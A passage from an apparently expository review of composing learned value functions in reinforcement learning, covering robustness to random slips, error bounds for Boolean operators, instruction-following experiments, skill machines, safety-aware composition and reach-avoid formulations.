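The theory guarantees so little that the best evidence about typical losses comes from experiments. In 2020, Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran one on their grid of four rooms, where the agent sometimes slipped and moved in one of the three directions it hadn't chosen. They composed functions for all 16 tasks and measured the returns over 100,000 episodes from random starting positions. They report that the resulting policies were identical or very close to the optimal ones.

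The test combined slipping with additional rewards along the way and tasks that ended in different places, both of which also depart from the theory. It therefore shows that the method can tolerate all three together in a small grid, but it provides less evidence about the effect of slipping alone.

In 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested slipping separately in grids of connected rooms with 4, 8 or 16 goals. They again compared the slice method with the base-task method, using slip probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For each probability, they trained all the functions from scratch and calculated the best possible return. They tested all 14 sets of goals in the smallest grid, excluding the empty and universal tasks, and samples of 222 and 682 sets in the two larger grids.

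At low slip probabilities, both methods came close to the best possible return in all three grids. As slipping became more likely, the best possible return fell, and both methods dropped further below it. The base-task method lost more than the slice method.

### Why small slips cost little

In these grids, an episode ends only when the agent chooses to stay at a goal, and slipping never affects that action. A slip can waste time, but it can't end the episode at the wrong goal, so the agent never incurs the wrong-goal penalty by accident. This avoids the problem that made the three-action example fail.

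For each wanted goal, the stored value is therefore the true return from going to that goal and ignoring the others. The agent picks the best goal again at every step, so if a slip brings it closer to another wanted goal, it can switch to that one. If the stored values are accurate, the agent does at least as well as one that commits to the best single goal from the start, by the argument behind generalised policy improvement.

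The stored values leave out the benefit of being able to switch goals later. Suppose one direction leads towards a single wanted goal and another leads towards two wanted goals that are slightly further away. After a slip, a second goal nearby could save a few steps, which might make the second direction better. But the agent would choose the first, because it compares only the distances to individual goals. When slips are rare, this benefit is small and changes the best action only where two directions are almost equally good.

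We can estimate how much time slipping wastes by considering a long corridor. With slip probability p, the agent moves forward with probability 1 − p and backward with probability p/3, and otherwise it bumps into a wall. On average, it advances 1 − 4p/3 cells per step. To cover ten cells, it needs about 10.7 steps if p is 0.05, but 30 steps if p is 0.5. At the step reward of −0.1 used in these grids, the extra steps reduce the total reward by about 0.07 when p is 0.05 and by 2 when p is 0.5. Reaching a wanted goal gives a reward of 2, so heavy slipping can cancel the whole reward.

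### What the gap between the methods measures

If the values were learned perfectly, the slice method and the base-task method would produce the same function at any slip probability, because OR, AND and two-level NOT are all exact within each slice. The difference between them must therefore come from learning errors.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also suspect learning errors, and they checked whether the gap depends on how often a formula uses NOT. Reflecting a value adds up the errors of three learned functions, whereas a maximum or minimum always returns one of its inputs. The table shows how much more the slice method earned with 16 goals. The first column is the share of the base tasks in the formula that appear with a NOT:

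| Share with NOT | Observations | No slipping | Slip 0.05 | Slip 0.2 | Slip 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.200 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.509 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.846 |
| 60–80% | 184 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 1.343 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.183 | 2.343 |

At a slip probability of 0.5, the gap grows steadily as formulas use more NOTs. The first and last rows have very few observations, but the three rows between them show the same trend. With eight goals, the gap at this slip probability was −0.330 for formulas with the fewest NOTs and 1.440 for those with the most. With four goals there was no clear trend, and each group had only one to six tasks.

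Slipping probably makes the values harder to learn. The same action in the same state can lead to different results, so each update is noisier, and each function got the same number of training steps at every slip probability.

We can't tell from the experiment how much of the remaining gap between the slice method and the optimum comes from learning errors and how much comes from taking the largest entry. Calculating the goal-oriented functions exactly from the known slip probabilities, instead of learning them, would separate the two. Any gap that remained would come from the method itself.

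In the object-collecting game, where neural networks estimate the values, the two methods performed almost identically at every slip probability from 0 to 0.5. Both stayed below the best possible return. NOT appeared only once across the five test tasks, so the base-task method had little opportunity to do worse.

### When the agent can pay to change the odds

Random outcomes don't always prevent exact composition. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof point to an exception in *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Infante, Jonsson and Gómez, 2022), which deals with Todorov's linearly solvable problems. In these problems, the agent can change the odds of each outcome but is penalized for doing so.

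A small example shows the difference. Suppose that, if the agent does nothing, it ends at g₁ or g₂ with equal probability. A wanted goal pays 1 and an unwanted one pays 0. With Todorov's control cost, the desirability z of the starting state is the average of e raised to each goal's reward:

| Wanted goals | Desirability z | Optimal value, log z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| g₁ | (e + 1)/2 ≈ 1.86 | 0.62 |
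| g₂ | (e + 1)/2 ≈ 1.86 | 0.62 |
| g₁ and g₂ | e ≈ 2.72 | 1 |

The last row follows from the others. Adding the desirabilities for g₁ and g₂ and subtracting the desirability for no wanted goals gives e + 1 − 1 = e, so the value is 1. Taking the maximum of the two stored values would give only 0.62.

This also works when the agent makes more decisions before reaching a goal, because Todorov's equation for z is linear at every step. The agent can start with the solution for no wanted goals and add the increase in desirability from each wanted goal. With n goals, it needs only n + 1 stored solutions to exactly solve all 2ⁿ tasks, one for each set of wanted goals.

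Infante and colleagues use this property to break a large problem into parts. They divide the states into regions, such as the rooms of a building, and learn subtasks for moving from one region to another. The value of leaving a room through a door depends on what lies beyond it, which the agent doesn't know at first. But the agent can combine the solutions for the individual doors using its current estimates of these values, which it improves as it learns. In an earlier paper, *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, Jonsson and Gómez (2016) also built a hierarchy of tasks from problems of this class.

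Many hierarchical methods first choose a subtask and then follow its policy, which can prevent them from finding the best overall plan. Infante and colleagues instead derive the agent's actions from the combined values, so their method can learn a globally optimal policy. Regions with equivalent dynamics can share subtasks. When the regions had few boundary states relative to the total number of states, the method needed significantly fewer samples than a learner without a hierarchy.

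## Does it work when the value functions are learned and the conditions are broken?

The proofs assume perfect value functions, but an agent that learns from experience has only estimates. In small environments, where the agent can store every value in a table, composed functions have given optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, even in tests that broke some of the theory's conditions. Neural networks make more mistakes. In a test with 162 tasks, agents that composed networks with the correct formulas succeeded in 92% of episodes. Larger environments are likely to be harder, because errors in learned values tend to grow with the distance to the goal.

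### Learning about every goal at once

Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified Q-learning so that each step updates the values for many goals. The agent doesn't need to know the goals in advance:

1. It starts with arbitrary values and an empty list of goals, and acts at random until an episode ends.
2. From then on, it usually takes the action with the largest stored value for any goal on the list, and occasionally a random one.
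3. After each step, it updates the value of the action it took for every goal on the list. If the episode continues, the target is the reward plus the best value in the next state for the same goal. If the episode ends at that goal, the target is the reward received. If it ends at a different goal, the wrong-goal penalty N replaces that goal's reward.
4. At the end of the episode, it adds the goal it reached to the list.

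The agent can update goals it isn't pursuing because the target uses the best next action for each goal, whatever the agent does next.

The table shows the algorithm running at the junction in task 1. The agent always takes action a, then alternates between B and A. All values start at 0, N is −50, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old value.

| Episode | Ends at | Goals on the list | Entry for a and A | Entry for a and B |
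|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | None | None | None |
| 2 | A | B | None | −1 |
| 3 | B | A, B | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | A | A, B | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | B | A, B | 8 | −2 |

In episode 4, the agent learns that stepping from the room to A is worth 9 if it is pursuing A and −51 if it is pursuing B. The 9 reaches the start one episode later, and both entries are then correct.

The agent still has no entry for C because it has never taken action b, so it can't detect that the AND of tasks 1 and 2 has a wanted goal. Composition only covers goals the agent has reached, so exploration matters more than it does for a single task. The 2020 algorithm favours goals that the training task rewards. In the 2022 version by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the agent picks a goal from its list at the start of each episode and pursues it throughout, whether or not the task rewards it.

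In the object-collecting game, where a neural network replaces the table, the agent updates the network for randomly chosen goals from the list.

### When the extra samples pay off

If a goal-oriented function takes c times as many samples to learn as an ordinary one, we can work out when learning it saves samples overall. Below, we compare against an agent that learns one ordinary function per goal, which is enough for every OR task.

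| Goals | Method | Goal-oriented functions | Fewer samples if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Base tasks | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Slices | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | Base tasks | 8 | 5 |
| 40 | Slices | 2 | 20 |
| 121 | Base tasks | 9 | 13.4 |
| 121 | Slices | 2 | 60.5 |

With four goals, the base-task method never saves samples, because it needs as many functions as there are goals and each takes more samples to learn than an ordinary one. But an agent that would otherwise learn every new task separately breaks even after enough tasks. If a goal-oriented function takes three times as many samples as an ordinary task (c = 3), learning two takes as many samples as learning six ordinary tasks, and learning eight takes as many as learning 24.

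Counting samples leaves out computation. An agent with 40 goals on its list makes 40 updates after every step.

Nangue Tasse reduces the number of samples needed by using the information about dynamics in the goal-oriented function. Between real steps, the agent recalls an earlier state and action, infers the next state from its stored values, and updates its values for all the goals again. Early in training these inferences are often wrong and would do harm, so the agent uses one only if the stored values satisfy the Bellman equations with a mean squared error of at most 0.00001. In a four-room grid where every cell was a goal, this greatly reduced the experience the agent needed.

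He also tested the lifelong-learning method, which stores a new function only when no formula over the old tasks describes the new task. The test used a grid with 40 goals, in which the agent occasionally slipped. In theory, the agent ends up with between 6 and 40 functions, depending on the order of the tasks. With randomly chosen tasks, it learned almost as quickly as with the best possible order.

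### Breaking the conditions in small environments

In 2020, Nangue Tasse and colleagues composed the same 16 tasks in the four-room grid with deterministic moves, before they tested slips. Each step gave a reward of −0.1, and reaching a wanted goal gave 2. They used four versions of the grid, made by combining two changes.

One change was a bonus for being near a goal:

(0.1/|G|) Σ_g exp( −|s − g|²/4 )

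Here |s − g| is the distance between the agent and goal g. G appears to be the set of the task's desired goals, because the same set determines where the agent gets the reward of 2. If so, the rewards before the end of an episode differ between tasks, which the theory doesn't allow. The other change was that an episode ended only at one of the task's desired goals, so the tasks no longer shared the same end states.

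The researchers tested every composed policy with the original rewards. When all the conditions held, the policies were optimal. With one or both changes, most of the 16 policies were still optimal or very close to it.

The bonus violated the conditions only mildly. In a task with two wanted goals, it is at most about 0.05 per step, and it is below 0.001 four cells from a goal. Every step before a goal still has a negative reward, so the agent gains nothing by waiting, and the bonus makes only a short detour worthwhile. Two tasks with large penalties for different kinds of floor would be a much harder test.

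In the object-collecting game, networks learned to collect blue objects and squares from images. Nangue Tasse and colleagues combined them for OR, AND and "one or the other but not both", and averaged the returns over 1,000 episodes with random starting positions for the agent. They then made the game harder in three ways:

- The objects moved to random positions at the start of each episode.
- The agent collected an object by touching it, with no separate pick-up action.
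- Only a wanted object ended the episode.

With these rules, a wanted object can block the way to the objects behind it, and the learned values had large dips as a result. The agent could still use these values for the three kinds of combined task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the performance as strong, and expect the networks' errors to matter far more than the broken conditions. They give the returns only in graphs, so it is hard to say exactly how much the changes lowered them.

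Nangue Tasse's thesis adds an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in four rooms. The robot's state is 29 numbers, and its joints have 8 continuous controls. To make learning feasible, he gave the robot rewards along the way and let episodes end only at wanted goals. He combined "top" and "left" in the same three ways. The thesis shows paths from different starting points but gives no success rates.

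He also tested networks on 15 objects, with three shapes and five colours. After learning four base tasks, the agent had to work out a formula for each of three new tasks from the rewards it received. It performed better from the start of training than an agent that learned each task from scratch. In a second test, its four stored tasks weren't enough to distinguish all the objects. For a task whose only goals were yellow boxes, the agent first went to yellow objects of any shape, then learned a new function to do better. These results come from only four runs.

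### How errors pass through a formula

Suppose every stored entry is within ε of its true value. The thesis proves the following limits on the error after one operation:

- **OR and AND**: ε
- **NOT, by reflection**: 3ε
- **NOT, revised version**: ε

A maximum or minimum returns one of its inputs, so its error can't exceed ε, but the reflection combines three estimates, so its error can reach 3ε. At the junction, the slice for A in a task where A isn't a desired goal has a true value of −2 for action a. The universal and empty values are 8 and −2. If the agent's estimates are −3, 9 and −1, each is off by 1, and the reflection gives 9 − 1 + 3 = 11, which is 3 more than the correct value of 8.

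The limit depends on how deeply the NOTs in a formula are nested, because each layer adds at most 2ε. The number of ORs and ANDs doesn't affect it. "Task 1 or task 2 but not both" has one layer of NOT, so its limit is 3ε.

The revised NOT is for tasks with two reward levels. The agent checks whether its estimate is closer to the universal entry or the empty one and returns the other.

Nangue Tasse's proof of the lower limit assumes that this check always gives the right answer. It does if ε is less than a quarter of the gap between the universal and empty values, but larger errors can make it wrong. At the junction, the gap for A is 10, so the check can fail when errors exceed 2.5. Suppose the estimates are 5 for the universal task, −5 for the empty task and 1 for the task itself, each off by 3. The 1 is closer to 5 than to −5, so the agent treats A as a wanted goal and returns −5. The correct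 value is 8, so the error is 13. The reflection would have given 5 − 5 − 1 = −1, an error of 9. Without the assumption, the limit for the revised NOT is 5ε, which is worse than the reflection's.

Discounting makes this more likely for distant goals. If a wanted goal gives a reward of 1, an unwanted goal and each step give 0, and γ is 0.95, the gap is 0.36 for a goal 20 steps away and 0.08 for a goal 50 steps away. The estimation error must stay within about 0.09 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The slice method avoids the problem because the agent already knows which goals are wanted and doesn't have to infer this from the values. Its entries are always within ε.

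An accurate value also doesn't guarantee the right action. In the four-room grid, each wasted step lowers the total reward by 0.1. To be sure of avoiding wasted steps, the agent needs composed values within 0.05 of the truth, because the values of two actions can be wrong in opposite directions. Choosing a wanted goal over an unwanted one at the same distance needs much less accuracy, because their rewards differ by about 2. An agent with moderate errors may therefore take a longer route than necessary and still reach the right goal.

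These limits describe the worst case, but taking a maximum also overestimates on average. Suppose two entries have the same true value, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is too high in three cases out of four, and its average error over all four cases is 0.5 too high. The agent takes a maximum over all the goals whenever it chooses an action, so with 40 goals it almost always finds an estimate that is too high.

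### Following written instructions

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds in which an agent receives instructions in English. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues used one with boxes, balls and keys in six colours, making 18 kinds of object. They trained nine goal-oriented functions, one for each of the three shapes and six colours, and each function consisted of 18 networks, one per goal.

T5, a language model with 60 million parameters, translated each instruction into a formula such as "red AND ball". The agent composed the value functions as the formula specified and tried the resulting policy 50 times. The language model then learned from the average result, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −2. Each of the 18 instructions combined one colour with one shape, so the experiment tested only AND.

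After the agent had mastered one instruction, the second took 86% fewer training steps on average when the language model started with parameters learned from ordinary text, but only 6% fewer when it started with random ones. By the last instruction, the reductions were 98% and 80%, respectively.

These figures count only the steps for training the translator, after the agent had already learned all nine skills, so they are weak evidence of how many samples composition saves. The difference between 86% and 6% comes from the language model, since both agents used the same skills. Cohen and colleagues also trained the translator by checking its formulas directly against the correct ones, without running any policies. It learned faster and more consistently this way, which shows that mistakes by the composed policies and randomness in the environment had been slowing it down.

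The researchers trained each skill until it succeeded in at least 98% of episodes. They found that at lower success rates, errors compounded when the agent combined skills, and these errors made it harder for the translator to learn. The finished skills succeeded 99.5% to 100% of the time.

The wrong-goal penalty was only −0.1, the same as the reward for picking up an unwanted object. The usual formula would require −2.1 times the diameter of the environment. Even so, Cohen and colleagues saw no discernible effect of the smaller penalty on the success rate of the composed policies.

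The structure of the slices explains this. If goals have two reward levels and the penalty equals the lower one, the slice for a wanted goal is the ordinary value function of the task where only that goal is wanted. The slice for an unwanted goal is the ordinary value function of the empty task, where no goal is wanted. For each goal, OR, AND and NOT only choose between these two functions. Taking the largest entry at the end is then an OR of single-goal tasks, and OR is exact for ordinary value functions when the dynamics are deterministic. At the junction, a penalty of 0 still gives −2 and 6 for the AND of tasks 1 and 2.

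But the agent no longer learns how to reach unwanted goals. With a penalty of 0, the task 1 slice for B has a value of −1 for stepping from the room to either A or B. The agent couldn't use this function to solve task 2 from a list of rewards, because the values don't show which step leads to B.

### A larger test with OR and NOT

In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to 162 instructions, such as "pick up a box that is not yellow". They trained only the universal and empty functions, and built the nine skills by picking slices from them. GPT-4 replaced T5 as the translator. It proposed ten formulas at a time, and the agent tried each one for 100 episodes. If a formula succeeded at least 92% of the time, GPT-4 received it as an example for later instructions.

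| Agent | Success rate | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 98% | 19 million |
| Composed skills, correct formulas given | 92% | 19 million for the skills |
| Composed skills, GPT-4 translations | 92% | 19.6 million |
| One network for all instructions | About 80% | 21 million |

Composition did better than the single network even when the researchers counted the steps spent learning the skills. In a separate test that held back half of the instructions from training, GPT-4's translations worked about as well on those as on the ones the agent had trained on. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the agent did no better than the single network, because it generalised poorly from its earlier formulas.

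The second row is the most useful for judging composition because it involves no translation errors. The failure rate rose from 2% for single skills to 8% for combinations. Cohen and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to inaccurate policies and randomness in the environment. Some combined tasks may also be harder, since three kinds of object are red but only one is a red ball.

Learning the skills took many steps. The universal function needed 18 million, or one million for each goal, and the empty function needed one million. In this implementation, the number of samples grew in proportion to the number of goals, unlike in the small grids.

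The formulas were also short. The 162 instructions consist of 18 pairs of a colour and a shape with 8 formulas each, plus 9 single attributes and their negations. No formula had more than two attributes, although 18 goals allow 262,144 different tasks. The other tests with networks covered even fewer goals:

| Test | Goals | Combined tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 4 | 3 |
| Object-collecting game, 2020 | 6 | 3 in each version |
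| Fifteen objects | 15 | 3 in each version |
| BabyAI, 2021 | 18 | 18 |
| BabyAI, 2025 | 18 | 162 |

The experiments with 40 and 121 goals used tables in small environments, so they don't show how well networks handle that many goals.

### Goals that are far away

Other researchers study how to learn values for reaching any state from any other, usually without combining tasks. Their results matter here because an error in the learned distance to a goal directly causes an error in that goal's composed value.

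*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives two reasons why these errors build up over long distances. First, a long-distance value depends on shorter ones, which may still be wrong when the agent uses them. Second, repeatedly taking a maximum favours estimates that are too high, and each update passes the error further back.

They learn from recorded routes instead of new exploration. Their method splits a route at its midpoint, then splits each half again until only single steps remain. It learns the values of the single steps first and works back up to the whole route. If the value of reaching a goal d steps away is γ^d, the two halves combine by multiplication:

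V(s,g) = V(s,w) · V(w,g)

where w is the midpoint. This involves no maximum, and a route of 1,024 steps needs only 10 rounds of combination. Updating one step at a time can need a chain of 1,024 updates. But a recorded route may not be the shortest, so the method also has a second part that looks for shorter routes by joining pieces of different recordings. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, a standard set of navigation and manipulation tests, it raised the best average success rate from 55% to 64%.

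An earlier method also builds long routes from shorter ones, but it considers every possible intermediate state and keeps the best. Piękos, Ramesh and colleagues show in *Efficient Value Propagation with the Compositional Optimality Equation* that when values are stored in a table, this method converges exponentially faster than the ordinary Bellman update. Jeon and Lee object that when value estimates are noisy, the state that looks best is often one whose value is overestimated.

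*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple model in which the typical error in the estimated distance to a goal is a fixed fraction σ of that distance. If σ is 1%, the estimate for a goal 10 steps away is typically off by a tenth of a step. For a goal 1,000 steps away, it is typically off by 10 steps, which is far more than the difference between moving towards the goal and moving away from it. Choosing a nearer subgoal first reduces the effect of these errors but doesn't remove it.

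Under the same model, a composed agent could sometimes choose the wrong goal. Suppose a wanted and an unwanted goal are both 1,000 steps away, each step has a reward of -0.1, and the wanted goal gives 2.1 more reward. The typical error in each value is then about 1. If the errors are independent, the unwanted goal has the higher estimated value about 7% of the time.

Some errors come from the shape of the environment as well as the distance. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) found that a standard network gave high values to places a short straight-line distance from the goal, even when a maze wall separated them from it. A composed agent with such values could head for a wanted goal that takes a long detour to reach when another is nearby.

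To find the cause, they swapped the networks between two training methods. The standard method leaked less through the walls with a network designed to represent distances, so the problem came largely from the type of network. But the other training method, which had worked well in mazes with that network, almost always failed at robot manipulation. Kang and colleagues therefore designed a new network that turns the state and the goal into points and uses the distance between them as the estimate. Their full method, which also plans through subgoals, had the best results on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets.

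These benchmarks give the agent one goal and measure whether it gets there. A composed agent also has to compare the values of different goals to decide which one to pursue. A network could reliably guide the agent to either of two goals and still rank the farther one as closer, and single-goal success rates wouldn't reveal this error.

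## Can tasks with an order of steps or something to avoid be combined too?

Yes, but the agent has to store or compute more than the basic method requires. Skill machines add a record of broken rules to the state, then work through a task one stage at a time. Safety-aware composition adds penalties for crossing certain regions on the way to a goal. Reach-avoid methods replace the total reward with the highest or lowest reward along a path. They split many complex tasks exactly into simpler ones, but the agent must still solve for new value functions for the combined task.

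### What AND and NOT leave out

In the basic method, "coffee AND office" means reaching a single place that is both, rather than going from one to the other. "NOT decoration" removes the reward for ending at a decoration, but the agent can still break one on its way somewhere else.

We can't make only some tasks penalize the agent for breaking decorations either, because all the tasks must share the same step rewards. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) write in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that the basic algebra "cannot handle problems of avoidance".

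Running one learned skill after another is enough for some ordered tasks. An agent that has learned to collect blue objects and to collect boxes can collect a blue object and then a box. But running those two skills in order isn't enough to collect a blue object that isn't a box, followed by a box that isn't blue. This example comes from *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), which combines Boolean operations within each stage with a fixed order between stages.

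### Skill machines

The method describes the environment with propositions, which are facts such as "at a coffee machine" that are true or false in each state. Some propositions also serve as constraints. If a constraint's proposition changes during a stage, the agent marks the constraint as broken until the next stage begins.

A goal is now everything that is true when the agent chooses to stop, including the marks. Stopping at the coffee machine after breaking a decoration is a different goal from stopping there with all decorations intact. The agent still has the usual objective of maximizing discounted reward, and it gets 1 for stopping at a wanted goal and 0 for everything else. All the tasks again share their states, dynamics and step rewards, so the Boolean operations on goal-oriented functions are exact if the dynamics are deterministic.

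Each constraint doubles the number of states. The office grid in the paper has 120 positions, so adding one constraint for decorations makes 240 states. The paper's version of the object-collecting game has five constraints, so it has 32 times as many states as it would without them.

The agent needs one goal-oriented function for each proposition and each constraint, which makes 11 in the office. To choose between their combinations, it uses a finite-state machine, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. For "deliver coffee to the office without breaking decorations", the important events are:

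| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reach coffee | Has coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| No coffee yet | Break a decoration | Failed | 0 | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reach the office | Finished | 1 | 1 |
| Has coffee | Break a decoration | Failed | 0 | 0 |

The agent then solves the task as follows:

1. It calculates the value of each event by planning over the diagram. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching coffee is worth 0.9 because it leads to an event worth 1.
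2. In each stage, it picks the event with the highest value as its target and treats events with a value of 0 as things to avoid.
3. In the first stage, it composes the function for "coffee AND NOT decoration AND NOT decoration constraint broken", and follows it to a coffee machine.
4. It clears the marks, moves to the second stage and does the same with "office" in place of "coffee".

The planning uses only the diagram, which software can generate from the task's formula, so the agent needs no model of the environment.

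Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this procedure completes any task that can be completed, as long as the agent can bring about every event in the diagram from any state. They don't claim that it takes the fewest steps. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 4 steps from the agent and 3 from the office. The first stage ends at any coffee machine, so the agent goes to the nearer one and takes 12 steps in total, while going to the other would have taken 7. A Boolean formula can't distinguish the two machines because the same propositions are true at both.

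Another theorem in the paper states that every task has a skill machine that gives an optimal action the highest value. But the theorem allows ties, so a machine that gives every action a value of 0 also satisfies it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent can find the shorter route.

Two tests show what happens when the condition on events fails. In the first, one coffee machine was a trap that the agent couldn't leave. When the agent started near that machine, it entered the trap and never reached the office. In the second, the task was to reach the office, but not before getting coffee. The diagram included an event for being at both places at once, which would finish the task immediately. The agent chose this event because it had the highest value, but no such place existed, so the agent failed from every starting position. In both tests, the agent learned the optimal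 policy when it used the composed skills to guide further Q-learning.

When the condition held, the results were much better. The agent trained its office skills once, for 100,000 steps, and reused them for four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol the rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Over 60 runs, the composed skills came close to the best returns without further training. Ordinary Q-learning had 400,000 steps for each experiment and failed completely on the hardest task.

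In the object-collecting game, composed networks were also close to optimal on average over 100 runs. But their errors compounded and sometimes caused failures in tasks with difficult constraints, such as collecting blue objects or squares but never blue squares. For Safety Gym, the paper shows example paths but gives no success rates, and the later comparison by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof had only two runs there.

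### Safety-aware composition

Leahy and colleagues keep the original states and change the rewards along the way. Their goals are labelled regions, each of which can contain many states. They define two kinds of safety:

- **Minimum violation**: the agent reaches a wanted region and enters as few other regions as possible on the way.
- **Prioritised safety**: the agent never enters a forbidden kind of region, and enters as few of the others as possible.

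Under both definitions, the agent takes a path to the goal that avoids all other regions if one exists. Otherwise, its path can depend on the definition. Suppose the task is "C AND NOT A", and the agent can reach C only by crossing either one A region or two B regions. Under minimum violation it crosses the A region, and under prioritised safety it crosses the two B regions.

The rewards put bad behaviour in order of severity. Each penalty is the one before it times a number at least as large as the longest detour the agent might need. If that number is 20 and an ordinary step gives −0.1, the rewards are:

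| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Taking an ordinary step | −0.1 |
| Entering a region other than the goal being pursued | −2 |
| Entering a forbidden region (prioritised safety only) | −40 |
| Ending at the goal being pursued when the task doesn't want it | −40 |
| Ending at any other region | −800 |

Under minimum violation, all three operators keep their usual formulas. The penalty for entering a region depends on the goal the agent is pursuing, but not on the task. For any given goal, the step rewards are therefore the same for every task, and the route total d(s,a,g) includes the new penalties. Leahy and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and the stored functions are optimal, composing functions this way gives the same behaviour as training directly on the combined task.

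Prioritised safety needs more work because "NOT A" has to penalise entering A more heavily than other tasks do. The agent can't get a value function for "NOT A" by reflection, so it trains one for each negated task. To use these functions in a longer formula, it first rewrites the formula so that NOT applies only to single tasks. It can then take the maximum for OR and the minimum for AND, but the result for AND is no longer always correct.

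For example, suppose three routes lead from a fork to C, one through A, one through B, and one through two other regions, D and E. For "C AND NOT A AND NOT B", the agent should take the route through D and E. But the best route in the function for "NOT A" goes through B, and the best route in the function for "NOT B" goes through A. In both functions, the value of a first step towards D is calculated as if the agent will turn back and take that function's best route, because doing so has a higher value than crossing two regions. Wherever the agent goes from the fork, the minimum of the stored values is highest for going back, so it goes back and forth forever.

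Leahy and colleagues call this chattering, and it has the same cause as the failure of AND for ordinary values. They can guarantee correct behaviour in two cases. In the first, the agent uses only one negated function at a time, so it must learn "NOT A AND NOT B" as a single task in advance. In the second, it stores extra versions of its functions that let it cross certain regions for a smaller penalty. With n regions, it might need 2ⁿ versions.

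Composition can also be extended to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot, where the agent can't compare every possible action. Instead, for a given goal, the agent compares the values of the two stored policies and follows the one with the higher value for OR and the one with the lower value for AND. This works only for minimum violation, and the agent has to learn each NOT separately.

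They tested the method in a small grid, in the object-collecting game and in a three-dimensional physics simulation. In the grid, where they calculated exact values, prioritised safety often worked without the extra conditions. For the simulation, they trained networks for up to 4 million steps on random layouts, then for another million on the layout used in the demonstration. The paper shows example paths from the best of four training runs but gives no success rates, so the tests show that the method can work, but not how reliably. The penalties made training harder, so in the game they trained the agent to reach objects before adding the penalties.

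### Best and worst moments instead of totals

When an agent maximises total reward, a large enough reward can make up for a safety violation. Reach-avoid methods prevent this by changing the objective. They use a function r that is positive at the target, and a function q that is positive in safe states. The value of a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … depends on the task:

- **Reach**: the highest r at any time, max_t r(s_t).
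- **Avoid**: the lowest q at any time, min_t q(s_t).
- **Reach-avoid**: max_t min{ r(s_t), min_{τ≤t} q(s_τ) }, which is positive only if the agent reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state.

The optimal reach-avoid value satisfies its own version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max_a V(s′) } }

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted version of this equation that an agent can learn from experience. They argue that sums of costs are only "proxies" for reaching a target safely, while the reach-avoid objective expresses it exactly.

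Even with the changed objective, the value of an AND task isn't always the minimum of the two tasks' values. Suppose the agent at the junction has to visit both A and C, and visiting a goal no longer ends the episode. Let r₁ be 1 at A and −1 elsewhere, and let r₂ be 1 at C and −1 elsewhere. The agent can reach either goal from the start, so both reach values are 1, and so is their minimum. But it can't go back from the room or the corridor, so it can't visit both goals, and the true value is −1.

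Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, prove that such a task is equivalent to a single reach task with a new target function:

r_new(s) = max{ min(r₁(s), V₂(s)), min(r₂(s), V₁(s)) }

V₁ and V₂ are the optimal reach values for the two targets, so reaching one target counts only if the agent can still reach the other from there. At A, r₁ is 1 but V₂ is −1, so the new target function is −1. It is also −1 at C and everywhere else, which gives the correct value of −1 at the start. If we add a path from A to C, V₂ at A becomes 1, and so do the new target function at A and the value at the start.

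A similar proof covers reaching a target and staying safe forever afterwards. This is a reach-avoid task whose target function is min(r(s), V_avoid(s)), so reaching the target counts only if the agent can stay safe from there.

Both theorems require deterministic dynamics and a finite number of states and actions. The agent also needs some memory, because the right action in a state can depend on whether it has already visited a target. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state to record the best or worst value of each objective so far. They prove that remembering anything more can't improve the result.

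This is weaker than exact composition because the agent still has to solve the simpler task that the stored functions V₁ and V₂ define. Sharpless and colleagues' algorithm learns the two parts and the combined task at the same time. They compared it with ten other methods over 1,000 episodes in each of several simulated environments, including a fighter jet and a running robot. The algorithm came first or second on every task.

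Some tests also added random noise to the running robot's movements, a case the theorems don't cover. On the two-target task, the algorithm's peak success was more than 30% above the next best method at three of the four noise settings, including zero, and more than 15% above it at the fourth. On the reach-and-stay-safe task, it led by 8% to 22%, except at the highest noise level, where every method did poorly. These comparisons use the best of three training runs.

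### An algebra for longer tasks

Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, extend these results to tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". They first prove rules for replacing parts of a formula with their values:

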